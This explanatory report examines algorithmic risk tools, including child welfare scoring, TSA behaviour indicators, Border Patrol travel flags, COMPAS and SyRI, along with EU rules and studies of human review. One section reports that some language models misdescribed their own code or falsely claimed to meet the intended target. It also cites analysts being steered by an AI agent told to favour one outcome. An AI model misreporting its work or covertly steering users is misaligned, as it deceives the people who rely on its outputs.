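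Developers should leave an indicator out if, among people who are alike on all the other indicators, it is associated with more of the proxy and less of the true outcome, or the reverse. With Y as the true outcome, Y′ as the proxy, Z as the extra indicator and X as the others, this means that the average values of Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs. Leaving Z out also helps if the average value of Cov(Y, Z | X) is zero. The proof measures accuracy by squared error and assumes that the model adds a fixed amount for each unit of Z. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, extra information generally helps.

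Developers can calculate the second covariance from their data, but the first requires the outcome that nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem in a study of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They compared a model that used age and previous arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since they could not observe later crimes, they simulated them under a range of assumptions. The simpler model predicted crime better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than similar people elsewhere, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. A court cannot determine from these simulations which assumption is true.

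Their health example is more informative because the data include illness as well as the proxy. Some American health systems use a model that predicts medical spending to choose patients for extra care. Black patients tend to cost less than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model on 150 indicators, including past spending and demographics, and another on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, and a count of diagnosed diseases probably still misses some illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

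The same condition could apply to the AFST's probation records. If families with these records lose their children more often than otherwise similar families but do not harm them more often, dropping the records would improve predictions of harm. Researchers could partly test this with the hospital data by retraining the model without the records and checking whether its scores predict injuries better or worse.

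### Whether language models choose the right target

Analysts increasingly ask large language models to write the code for prediction models. Zhang and Coston tested whether this code would account for decision dependency. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for a child welfare hotline, a healthcare programme and a job-training scheme. The child welfare records were synthetic and resembled Allegheny County's. In every setting, the aim was to predict what would happen to a person without the intervention.

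The prompt had seven versions, each with a different amount of guidance. Each model answered each version 30 times on each of four datasets, giving 9,240 responses. Two of the datasets were for child welfare, and the child welfare results below cover only one of them. Another language model judged whether the code used a suitable method, such as training only on people who had not received the intervention. Its judgments matched one researcher's on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models. Nobody ran the code. The table shows how often the code was written to predict the right target under three of the prompts.

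| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How the intervention affects outcomes, and how staff will use the predictions | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| The same | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| The exact target, assumption and method | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
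| The same | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models could evidently do the task, but in two of the three settings they seldom did it unprompted. On child welfare, they gave 34 suitable responses, of which 24 came from Claude Opus 5.5 and seven from Claude Fable 5.1. The other three models together gave three out of 90. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on job training because researchers who study cause and effect have written so much about that dataset.

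Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses mentioned that past decisions affect outcomes but did not account for this in the code. Most of these responses did warn that the code predicted risk under past practice. The older models' responses were more misleading. When the prompt described the setting, 8% of them wrongly claimed to estimate the intended target or misdescribed their own code.

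An analyst who knows enough to describe how the agency's decisions affect its data can get suitable code from the newer models, but a less informed analyst may not notice the error. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour. Even suitable code needs checking, because its method depends on the assumption that no unrecorded fact influenced both the decision and the outcome. When prompted to train only on people without the intervention, the newer models named any such assumption in just 21% of their suitable responses.

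Zhang and Coston's healthcare task used spending to represent medical need. In their child welfare task, the outcome was another report to the hotline within six months, much like the target that Allegheny County had dropped from the AFST in 2018. They did not test whether language models can detect a poor proxy.

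## Indicators without evidence or explanation

A model can predict the right outcome and still use unsupported, secret or unexplained indicators. An indicator is unsupported if no sound study shows that it predicts the harm, secret if the people it affects cannot find out what it is or how much it counts, and unexplained if it predicts the harm but nobody knows why. Critics who call a tool a "black box" may mean any of these, and the remedies differ. Publishing an unsupported indicator does not make it predictive, and a secret indicator may already be accurate. A validation study can confirm that an unexplained indicator works without showing why.

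Dana knows the officer asked about her missed court date, past cases link missed dates to later absences, and the likely reasons are easy to guess. Many of the indicators that American security agencies use are harder to defend than this one.

### The airport checklist

In 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, began looking for behaviour it believed to be a sign of stress, fear or deception. Its officers noted, for example, how a passenger swallowed or how wide their eyes were open. They sent some passengers for extra screening and referred others to the police.

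The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the science behind the programme in *Aviation Security* (2013). By then the TSA had spent about $900 million on it. The four meta-analyses GAO reviewed, covering more than 400 studies, found that people spot deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better. GAO also interviewed 25 of the officers, 21 of whom said some of the indicators were subjective. The share of passengers officers referred for more screening varied widely between airports.

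The one study in the TSA's favour, published by its parent department in 2011, reported that officers using the checklist found more high-risk passengers, such as people with fraudulent documents, than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, so they may have looked harder at the others. The airports also joined the study at different times of year, when the mix of passengers was different. And a fraudulent document is only a proxy for a threat, since most people who travel on one are presumably not planning an attack.

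The TSA then cut its list from 94 indicators to 36 and hired a contractor to search for supporting research. The TSA gave GAO 178 sources, which GAO assessed in *Aviation Security* (2017). GAO counted a source as valid evidence only if it was original research, met generally accepted research standards and supported the specific indicator the TSA cited it for.

| What the TSA cited | Sources |
|---|---|
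| News articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites | 137 |
| Publications that referred to research but did not present any | 21 |
| Original research that fell short of accepted standards | 5 |
| Sound research that did not bear on the indicator in question | 12 |
| Valid evidence | 3 |

The three valid sources supported eight of the 36 indicators. Seven of those had one source each, and one had two. The other 28 had no valid evidence.

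Some of those 28 indicators might work. GAO did not show that they are useless, and nobody has done the studies that would settle the question. But the TSA needs evidence both that the behaviour indicates fear or deception and that fear or deception indicates a threat to the aircraft. A passenger may be afraid of flying, or lying to her husband about where she is going, without posing a threat. Attackers are also extremely rare. If one passenger in ten million were planning an attack, and a behaviour were 100 times as common among attackers as among everyone else, about one in 100,000 passengers who showed it would be an attacker.

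In a wider audit that September, also called *Aviation Security* (2017), GAO found that the TSA had no data on how effective behaviour detection was in practice. Congress had already withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported on its evidence. The TSA ended the separate programme and moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening. Its parent department never accepted GAO's recommendation to limit funding, partly because it disputed GAO's analysis of the indicators. Officials nevertheless said the recommendation was one of several reasons for cutting posts. GAO reported in *Aviation Security* (2019) that trained screeners still used behaviour detection, mostly to support dog teams.

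### Suspicious driving

The US Border Patrol applies a similar idea to drivers. Tau and Burke (2025) describe the programme in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, an Associated Press report based on court files, government documents and interviews, including with eight former officials. Cameras along American roads, many hidden in traffic barrels, photograph number plates. Software matches each plate to a place to build what the agency calls the vehicle's "patterns of life". An algorithm flags vehicles whose movements look abnormal, and agents decide whether to act on the flag. They often ask local police to stop the car, and the police find a traffic offence to justify the stop. Officers call these "whisper" stops because they conceal the Border Patrol's tip.

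The Border Patrol sets its own criteria for what is suspicious, including driving on backcountry roads, using a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

In 2022 Alek Schott drove from Houston to a Texas town near the Mexican border and returned after one night. Federal agents knew that he had stayed at a hotel, met a female colleague there in the morning and driven with her to a business meeting. This context gave them a good explanation for the trip, but they still acted on the travel pattern and asked sheriff's deputies to stop him. The deputies held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

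In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving at 50 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had told them that his truck might contain contraband. He was delivering parcels for families with relatives in Mexico. A search found no contraband, but he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, and an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. His employer said the money came from customers who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to seize the money and vehicle. The employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees.

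These cases show that the flags can be wrong, but not how often. One former agent said that 85% of the stops in his programme found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another part of the Border Patrol knew of no successful stop based on number-plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". None of the three gave a count of stops. Their accounts could all be true, because they worked in different places and the former agent may have acted only on the patterns he found most convincing.

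Secrecy makes such a count hard to obtain. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that his reports usually describe a federal tip as "prior knowledge", without saying where it came from. Former officials said the agency had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its cameras. If police reports do not mention the flag, outsiders cannot match flags to the results of searches, and the agency may struggle to do so too.

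The details of the driving indicators are secret, and there is no public evidence that they work. Some make obvious sense, since a smuggler might well use back roads to avoid a checkpoint. But software that detects abnormal journeys can also flag a route that fits no theory of smuggling. For example, a nurse who switches to night shifts and a man who starts visiting his sick mother both make journeys that are unusual for them.

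After the investigation appeared, Senator Edward Markey wrote to the agency asking for details of its cameras and how it uses them, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection, had told Tau and Burke that it follows strict policies and constitutional protections but does not discuss specific operations for national security reasons. American courts have generally allowed police to record license plates on public roads, but some legal scholars think a network that tracks everyone might be different.

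### Predicting without a reason

Defenders of unexplained indicators point out that an indicator can predict an outcome without causing it, and that people can use it without knowing why it works. A sailor can predict a storm from a falling barometer without knowing any physics. If agencies had to explain every indicator, they would discard some that work and be tempted to make up reasons for others, which is easy to do. The TSA had an explanation for all 36 of its behaviours but valid evidence for only eight. An agency that has to choose should prefer an indicator backed by evidence, even if unexplained, to one that has only an explanation.

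Evidence for an indicator has to rule out chance. A developer who tests 1,000 worthless indicators at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 of them to look predictive. Testing those 50 again on new cases would leave two or three. The problem applies to travel data because software can search it for an enormous number of patterns.

Suppose Dana's court finds a correlation that does hold up in new cases. Among released defendants, 30% of those with prepaid phones miss court, compared with 12% of the rest, and nobody knows why. Prepaid numbers may change often, so the court's text reminders don't arrive, or people who expect to move away soon may avoid phone contracts.

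If lost reminders are the cause, the indicator will stop working once the court also sends letters, and a defendant could address the concern by giving her sister's number as well. If the cause is moving away, the indicator will keep working because the letters will go to an old address, and a defendant would do better to show the officer a new 12-month lease. A court that does not know the cause cannot tell which changes will make the indicator obsolete, and the defendant cannot tell what information to give.

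A court that releases defendants can detect an outdated indicator by monitoring who comes back. If it releases 100 defendants with prepaid phones every month, and the number who miss court drops from 30 to 12, staff will soon notice the change. Monitoring doesn't work for a court that jails the defendants it flags, because it can't see whether they would have come back, or for the Border Patrol, which learns nothing from smugglers it never stops. Even where monitoring works, it only corrects the estimates for later defendants and doesn't help anyone flagged while the indicator was out of date.

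An agency can reasonably use an unexplained indicator to decide who gets an extra text message. But if a flag can lead to a search or jail, the person flagged needs some way to respond to it, which is very difficult if nobody knows what the indicator is supposed to mean.

### Secrecy and evasion

Agencies often keep indicators secret to stop offenders from avoiding them. Customs and Border Protection argued in Texas that releasing records about its cameras would endanger officers and help people "avoid detection".

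This argument has some merit for indicators that are easy to change, such as a route or a rental car. Suppose the driving indicators flag 1,000 drivers, 100 of them smugglers. If the agency publishes the indicators and half of the smugglers change their habits, it catches 50 fewer, which harms public safety, and the share of flags that are correct falls from 10% to about 5%.

The loss from disclosing indicators may be smaller than it appears. A smuggler who learns that back roads attract attention and takes the highway instead has to pass the checkpoint he was trying to avoid. Regular smugglers can also work out some of the indicators from who gets stopped, while an innocent driver who is stopped once cannot. The argument for secrecy does not apply to facts that nobody can change, such as age or past convictions, which make up much of a typical criminal justice tool.

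It also doesn't justify keeping the results secret. The Border Patrol could publish how many drivers it stopped because of a flag, and how many of them were carrying contraband, without naming a single indicator or camera. An agency can also show its indicators to an auditor in confidence. In 2013, GAO left details that the TSA considered sensitive out of its public report and still told Congress that the evidence was missing.

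### What explaining a score can show

Some developers try to make tools easier to understand with feature attribution, which divides a person's score among the indicators that produced it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published the best-known method, SHAP, in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players. SHAP starts from an average score and measures how much the score changes as each indicator is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the indicators.

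In a formula like Dana's, each indicator's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between Dana's answer and the average answer. Suppose 30% of the court's defendants have missed a court date before, 40% are under 26 and 20% have another charge pending.

| Indicator | Dana's answer | Average answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a date before | 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.84 |
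| Under 26 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.36 |
| Other charge pending | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.10 |

With average answers, the log-odds would be −1.8, a risk of 14%. The contributions add up to 1.10, which raises Dana's log-odds to −0.7, a risk of 33%. The missed date accounts for most of the difference.

This breakdown helps people find mistakes. If a clerk had entered somebody else's pending charge on Dana's record, Dana would see it at once. The Dutch probation officers who used OxRec had no such breakdown.

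But the breakdown only describes the formula. The missed date would contribute the same +0.84 if Dana had been in hospital that day, if clerks had started recording late arrivals as missed dates, or if the +0.84 weight were itself a typing error. If the TSA turned its checklist into a points score, software could show a passenger exactly how many points he got for the way he swallowed, but there would still be no study showing that swallowing means anything. To find out whether an indicator is valid for these defendants, the court has to compare predictions about them with their actual outcomes.

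Even the main reason for a defendant's score depends on which other defendants they are compared with. If the court compared Dana only with other defendants under 26, her age would contribute nothing, although the formula and her estimate would not change.

Another kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, shows what would have changed the result. Dana's estimate would be 13% if she had never missed a date, or 21% if she were 26 or older. Both are below the court's 25% threshold, so either change would remove the flag. Dana can use this to see which entries are worth disputing. But a counterfactual can't show that a letter from the hospital would help, because the formula has no input for one.

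### Loomis and the trade secret

Eric Loomis could not get a breakdown of the COMPAS risk scores used at his sentencing. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

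Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score denied him due process because he could not check its accuracy, and because it was based on group data and took account of his sex. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times. The court said he could have corrected any wrong answers and argued that other information showed the scores to be inaccurate.

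In State v. Loomis, the defendant could check and dispute the facts COMPAS used, such as whether he had 12 arrests, but not how much each fact counted toward his risk score. Nobody had yet completed a validation of COMPAS for Wisconsin, so he could not use local results to test the score.

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use its scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score has to warn them that:

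- the weights are secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular updating;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge can learn from the warnings to be careful, but not whether a particular score is too high or too low. The limits are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge mentioned the score when he ruled out probation, yet the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight", because he later said he would have passed the same sentence without it.

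Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She thought the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. It did not decide whether using sex in the score violates the right to equal protection, because Loomis had not raised that claim.

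### SyRI and the unverifiable model

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud by linking records from different agencies. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. If the system found an increased risk of fraud, the ministry could send the agencies a risk report, which they could use to decide whom to investigate. A report could stay on file for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

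Civil rights groups, a trade union and two individuals challenged SyRI in court. The government refused to disclose the model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid them. It said that SyRI only compared existing records using a simple decision tree and did not predict whether anyone would commit an offence. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court said it could not verify this description because the government had given it nothing to check. The court ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

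According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the model worked, and the secrecy made it nearly impossible for suspects to challenge an investigation. These suspects were in a weaker position than Loomis, who at least knew he had a score and could read his answers.

The court objected to the SyRI legislation as it stood but did not prohibit fraud prediction, so a more open system might be lawful. It did not find that SyRI's indicators were inaccurate, and nobody outside the government could have shown that they were. It also left open whether a risk report counts as an automated decision under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. SyRI was separate from the risk model in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

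### What the EU's top court requires

The question that the court in The Hague left open came before the EU Court of Justice in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the EU court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract with the person, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*. In such cases, a credit agency cannot avoid the rule by arguing that it only supplies a number and that the bank makes the decision.

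An organisation therefore cannot avoid the rule just by having one company calculate the score and another act on it. But the phrase "draws strongly" leaves unclear how often a human must depart from a score before the rule stops applying. The judgment also did not settle how much the scoring company must explain.

The court took up that question in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her.

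The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (summarized in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a passage quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz notizen. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is the counterfactual explanation described above.

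According to the Swiss banking law centre CDBF, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests. A similar procedure in Wisconsin could have let a judge examine COMPAS's weights without publishing them. It would also suit an agency worried about evasion.

The two EU rulings deal mainly with secrecy. CK could learn, for example, that a recent change of address lowered her score, but the explanation need not include a study showing that people who move repay less often. The rulings also have limited reach in criminal justice, because a separate EU directive, rather than the GDPR, covers police and prosecutors' work on crime.

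### The AI Act's ban and its definition of AI

The EU's AI Act goes further than giving people a right to an explanation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, including their behaviour or movements. The preamble lists nationality, birthplace, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that cannot support such a prediction on their own. The ban does not cover AI that helps a human assess someone's involvement in a crime if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to that crime.

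The Act does not bind the US Border Patrol, but the agency's programme is a useful test of what the Act would prohibit. The preamble allows customs authorities to use AI to predict where drugs or illegal goods may be, for example from known trafficking routes, as long as the tool does not profile individuals. Watching a road that smugglers use would therefore be lawful. Flagging a particular driver as a likely smuggler purely because of his travel history looks much more like the prohibited practice. An agency might argue that an agent reviews each flag, but if the agent has only the same travel history, the review adds no facts about a crime.

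The word "solely" leaves many tools outside the ban. OxRec, for example, uses past offences as well as income and neighbourhood, and an officer makes the final assessment. The Act instead classes tools that help the police predict reoffending as high-risk, along with many systems for deciding on benefits and credit. Their developers must test accuracy, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. People affected by a decision will have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties come closer than the court rulings to requiring evidence, but they apply to the accuracy of the whole system, so a tool could pass with a few worthless indicators among its good ones.

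The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start date for these uses to 2 December 2027. Public authorities that already have such a system get until August 2030 to comply.

This applies only to tools that count as AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The definition clearly covers a machine-learned model like Epic's newer sepsis tool, but not a checklist like DASH, in which people chose the questions and an officer counts the ticks.

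People disagree about whether formulas such as Dana's and OxRec count as AI. Some argue that they do because software learned the weights from past cases, however simple the resulting formula. Others argue that they don't because the finished tool only multiplies and adds. The Commission's guidance of February 2025 gives the second view some support, because it includes logistic regression among the methods that can fall outside the definition when they do no more than basic data processing. The Dutch justice inspectorate nonetheless classed OxRec as AI.

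The definition depends on how a tool works, not on how good its evidence is. A formula fitted to thousands of cases and tested on thousands more may have to meet all the high-risk duties, but a list of suspicious behaviours like the TSA's, which officials wrote themselves and screeners apply by eye, would not have to meet any.

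## Whether human reviewers supply the missing context

Agencies that use risk tools usually say that the tool only advises and a person decides. The Dutch justice ministry said this about OxRec, and the AFST's developers say it about their tool. If someone who knows the circumstances checks every flag, it matters much less that the tool doesn't account for them.

Human reviewers supply the missing context only if they have facts that the tool lacks, can tell when those facts matter, and are free to act on them. Suppose Dana's court flags 100 defendants who, like her, had a good reason for missing an earlier date. Officers learn the reason in 50 of these cases, see that it matters in 40, and feel able to recommend release in 20. The other 80 defendants are still flagged for a missed date they could have explained, even though officers succeeded at each step in at least half of the cases that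 reached it.

Researchers have studied human review most closely in child protection, where staff often have only minutes to decide whether to investigate a report.

### Facts the score leaves out

Child protection tools score only a family's past records, while staff also know what the caller has just told the hotline.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussing 207 reports. Some teams could see a score from 1 to 20, like the AFST's, but the county told them to open it only after forming a first view.

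When the score disagreed with that view, staff often said the score lacked context. One team decided not to investigate a child who scored 19 because the concerns about the parents' drug use were old and the agency had already looked into them. Other teams pointed out that a family was already working with a social worker, or suspected that a score reflected allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight. Staff also judged how much to trust the person making the report. They tended to believe doctors and police officers, and to doubt parents in the middle of a divorce.

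Facts like these can change what an indicator means, but staff raised them selectively. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its own view, although such a score lacks the same context. Some objections also rested on the mistaken belief that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when the Douglas County tool did not use criminal records.

Staff mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". A score changed a team's decision in only two cases. In both, the team had decided not to investigate and reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one, 20 in the other). Across all the reports with scores, the researchers found no association between the score and the decision.

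The teams may have been right to stand by their own judgment. The study did not follow the children afterwards, so it does not show whether the context staff cited was a good reason to disregard the score. It also took place soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had little experience with it.

### Spotting a wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers check whether staff can recognise a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined screening decisions made with the AFST between August 2016 and December 2017. In that period, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes worked from incomplete histories and showed staff the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the score each family should have had. Their data also included the months before the tool was introduced and covered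 11,802 referrals, all of which staff were free to decide.

Staff were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The findings tended to support these decisions. The agency opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated.

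Staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale, where some families had an early version of the label that makes an investigation the default. They investigated 66% of all families with this label and 57% of those who had it by mistake. Before the tool existed, they had investigated 58% of the families whose scores would have earned the label. Some of the investigations of families labelled by mistake may have been reasonable, because most of the errors were small and many of these families probably fell just short of the cut-off.

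This study is limited evidence that reviewers supply missing context. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the decisions mainly against the correct score, which also lacks context. Staff could catch a computing error by looking up the correct records in the county's database, but they were often consulting the same facts that the tool should have used. That is easier than recognising the importance of a fact that no tool records. The staff had also all learned to assess families without a score, and the researchers wonder whether those who joined later would be as quick to check.

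### Better choices without following the score

The strongest evidence that reviewers can use context well comes from a randomised trial in another Colorado county. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. The software showed them a score for the risk of removal for a random selection of families and hid it for the rest. Staff wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was visible.

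The researchers then used statewide hospital records to find out what happened to the children. The group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, at about 132 per 1,000 children compared with 166. This result is uncertain (p = 0.068), with a 95% confidence interval from about 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 to three more. An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also lower in that group, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes before the trial, but not the method of combining them.

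Staff achieved this even though seeing the scores made them no more likely to investigate children overall (about 30% either way) or high-scoring children in particular. They seem to have chosen better with the scores, however. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits later, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without scores.

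Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The teams' notes offer some support for this. Teams with a score were more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior", each by about four percentage points. Almost all the benefits came from difficult cases, such as those whose notes contained "unclear" or a question mark. But the notes cannot show whether the score itself helped or whether seeing any number would have reminded staff to think about the family's past. The trial is also part of a research programme led by two of the AFST's developers.

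One possible reason the Douglas County teams seemed to get so little from a similar tool is that they deliberated before seeing the score, so they already had a decision to defend when they saw it. Teams in the trial heard the allegation, looked at the score and then deliberated. Nobody has tested this explanation. The Douglas County teams may also have benefited in ways the study could not detect, since it had no data on the children's later health, which is where the trial found improvement.

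Studies elsewhere differ on how much scores change decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors with access to a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Unlike the teams in Colorado, these supervisors evidently responded to the level of the score.

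Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found that showing staff risk scores had only small effects in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical problem, staff could see the scores at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones. When staff saw the scores, they investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families, but the effect faded with time. This comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because morning and afternoon teams received slightly different kinds of report and, for the period before the tool was introduced, the researchers had no reliable record of which meetings took place in the morning.

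### Errors before and after the AFST

None of these studies compares the numbers of unnecessary investigations and missed cases in a county before and after it adopted a tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) makes that comparison for Allegheny County, using referrals up to September 2019. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped to build the AFST under contract to the county.

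The table converts their results into numbers per 1,000 referrals. It covers only referrals that staff could dismiss. A referral involves Black children if it names at least one Black child.

| Per 1,000 referrals | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child removed within six months | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
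| Investigated, but no child removed within six months | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, but no allegation substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the first row false negatives and the other two false positives. They count staff decisions rather than the tool's flags, as a share of all referrals, so their figures are not comparable with the false positive rates in earlier sections. Every figure fell for both groups, and all the decreases were statistically significant.

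Other changes in the county could have produced the same pattern. To check, the researchers looked at allegations of abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. False positives rose among these cases, so a general improvement in the county's reports is unlikely to explain why they fell elsewhere. The researchers could not run the same check on missed cases, because staff never dismiss these referrals.

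A harder problem is that the researchers define errors by later removals, the same proxy that the AFST predicts. If the tool steered investigators towards the families most likely to lose their children, this measure would show fewer missed cases even if other children were in more danger. Substantiation is a useful second measure because investigators decide whether an allegation is true without seeing the score. But substantiation is still an official judgment, and an investigation can help a family even if it doesn't confirm the allegation.

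The results also differ by level of risk. Missed cases fell only among families with the highest scores. In that group, more investigations led to no removal, but fewer ended without a substantiated allegation. Among families with lower scores, both kinds of false positive became less common.

The high-risk protocol probably caused much of the change at the top of the scale. Because the protocol limits what staff can do with context, the improvement there is poor evidence that they used context well. The protocol does seem to have made staff more consistent. Before the AFST, some screeners investigated Black families far more often than white ones, and afterwards the differences between screeners narrowed. In the highest-risk group, the racial gap in investigations shrank by 65%, from 9.2 percentage points to 3.2. The county's summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models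 in Child Welfare*, reports an 83% reduction, but the 2026 article's figures are more recent.

### When judges overrule the tool

An override improves matters only if the reviewer chooses the right cases. Dana's court flags 200 defendants, of whom 70 would miss their hearing. The court treats a missed hearing as three times as bad as a needless bail order, which counts as one unit of harm. Suppose a judge overrules the tool and releases 40 of the flagged defendants without bail. If she picks them at random, about 14 will miss court and 26 will appear, so she avoids 26 units of harm and causes 42. If she instead asks each defendant about earlier absences and picks well, perhaps only four of the 40 will miss court, and she avoids 36 units and causes 12. To at least break even, she has to find a group in which no more than a quarter will miss court.

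Most judges do not seem to supply the missing context. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. Meehl had warned of this problem when he said that people see too many "broken legs", meaning exceptional facts that justify overriding a formula's prediction.

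The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. According to Angelova and colleagues, these judges appeared to rely more on relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. So useful context was available in at least some cases, but most judges could not distinguish it from details that were merely vivid.

Overrides can also reintroduce bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by the economist Alex Albright, which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to overrule a low or moderate risk rating if the defendant was Black.

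Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial, published in 2023, in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment for only some cases, chosen at random. The assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial involved only one judge, so others might respond differently.

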